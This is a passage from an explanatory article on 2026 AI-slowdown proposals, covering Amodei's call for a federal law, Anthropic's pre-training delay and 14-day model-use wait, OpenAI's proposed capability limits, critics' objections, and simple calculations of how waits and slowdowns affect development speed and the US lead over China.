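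Trump refused, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Alberto also quotes the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, which called the essay an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance. The newspaper's attack was not a formal reply from Beijing, and later that month both governments agreed to set up their channel for AI incidents.

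### What the companies have done

The first of Amodei's steps has gone furthest, with evaluators now working inside Anthropic and OpenAI. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, calls for a federal law that would require risk assessments, testing and embedded evaluators, prevent full recursive self-improvement and pace frontier development. The companies have also slowed some of their own work, and Anthropic said that day that it had postponed pre-training, the first and most expensive stage of building its next model, by at least six weeks, from November to January. *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (UA.News, 2026) reports that dozens of engineers have moved from improving capabilities to safety and security work, but that smaller research projects continue and will make up some of the lost time.

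Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on more capable ones, with an exemption for safety research. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Freedom Bunker reports that he compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. The comparison is apt, because a company can keep working with its old model during the wait and loses only the extra speed that the new one would have provided. If the new model makes research *s* times as fast as the old one does, a wait of *w* days costs

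*w* × (1 − 1/*s*) days.

| Speed with the new model | Cost of a 14-day wait | Cost of a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 3 days | 21 days |
| 2 times | 7 days | 45 days |
| 10 times | 13 days | 81 days |

The rule therefore slows development little now and would slow it more as AI took over the research. It also limits how often each model can help to build the next. If models could otherwise design their successors almost instantly, a 14-day wait would still allow 26 generations a year, and a 90-day wait would allow four. Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI considers the proposed waits too short, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. The possibility of 26 generations a year supports his view, at least of the 14-day wait.

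OpenAI published its own essay hours later, proposing limits on how much smarter than people AI may become. In *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, Landymore (2026) quotes Altman saying that the limits could rise as confidence in safety measures and human capabilities grow. Both companies are still competing. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* remarks that Anthropic, like its rivals, kept announcing more powerful models after the September essay, although The Straits Times reports that it has recently paused general releases of new frontier models.

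Critics doubt that Anthropic will support the law its chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes. Common Dreams quotes Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI, who says that Anthropic's lobbyists have backed only one federal bill, an industry draft from October that would have preempted some state laws and let the government block models only when catastrophe was imminent. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project raise the more basic objection that nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do, so approving models one by one could give dangerous work an official endorsement. Freedom Bunker quotes Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, as complaining that Amodei has no plan for keeping officials in line.

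### Who gains from a slowdown

The companies that slowed down in 2026 still compete with others that did not. Freedom Bunker reports that Google has released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October, and that Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" because American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. OpenAI says that its September pause hurt its competitive position and that it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards. A federal law could hold American companies to the same standards, but not their Chinese rivals.

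How much a slowdown would help China depends on the size of the American lead and on where Chinese progress comes from. Suppose the lead is seven months, as Finke estimates, and China keeps advancing at the speed at which both countries advance now. If American developers slow to a fraction *f* of that speed, China catches up after

7 / (1 − *f*) months.

If Chinese developers kept their present pace, they would catch up in 35 months if the Americans slowed to 80% of their present speed, 14 months if they slowed to half, and seven if they stopped. But Chinese developers also learn from American research and train on the output of American models. If half of their progress depended on American progress, they would slow down too, and each of these periods would double. The American lead would then last for years under a moderate slowdown, but only a little over a year under a complete halt.

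Amodei wants to slow AI development while protecting the American lead over China. The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) reports that he would combine American regulation with tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, a block on Chinese access to data centres abroad, and better protection against the theft and distillation of models. He asked Congress to pass the Match Act, the AI Overwatch Act and the Chip Security Act for this purpose.

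These measures would give American developers more time, but they make Amodei's third step harder. China has little reason to join a slowdown led by a country that is also trying to keep it behind, and the Global Times complained about such barriers. If Washington relaxed the controls in return for verified limits, it would give up part of the protection that his domestic slowdown depends on.

Amodei continues to oppose a full pause, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are the danger of authoritarian states developing powerful AI first, the benefits of AI, and his belief that companies can build it safely. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz asks him whether he would want an indefinite pause if every relevant country joined. His answer would show whether the disagreement is mainly about China and verification, or whether he would oppose a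 pause even under a perfectly verified treaty.
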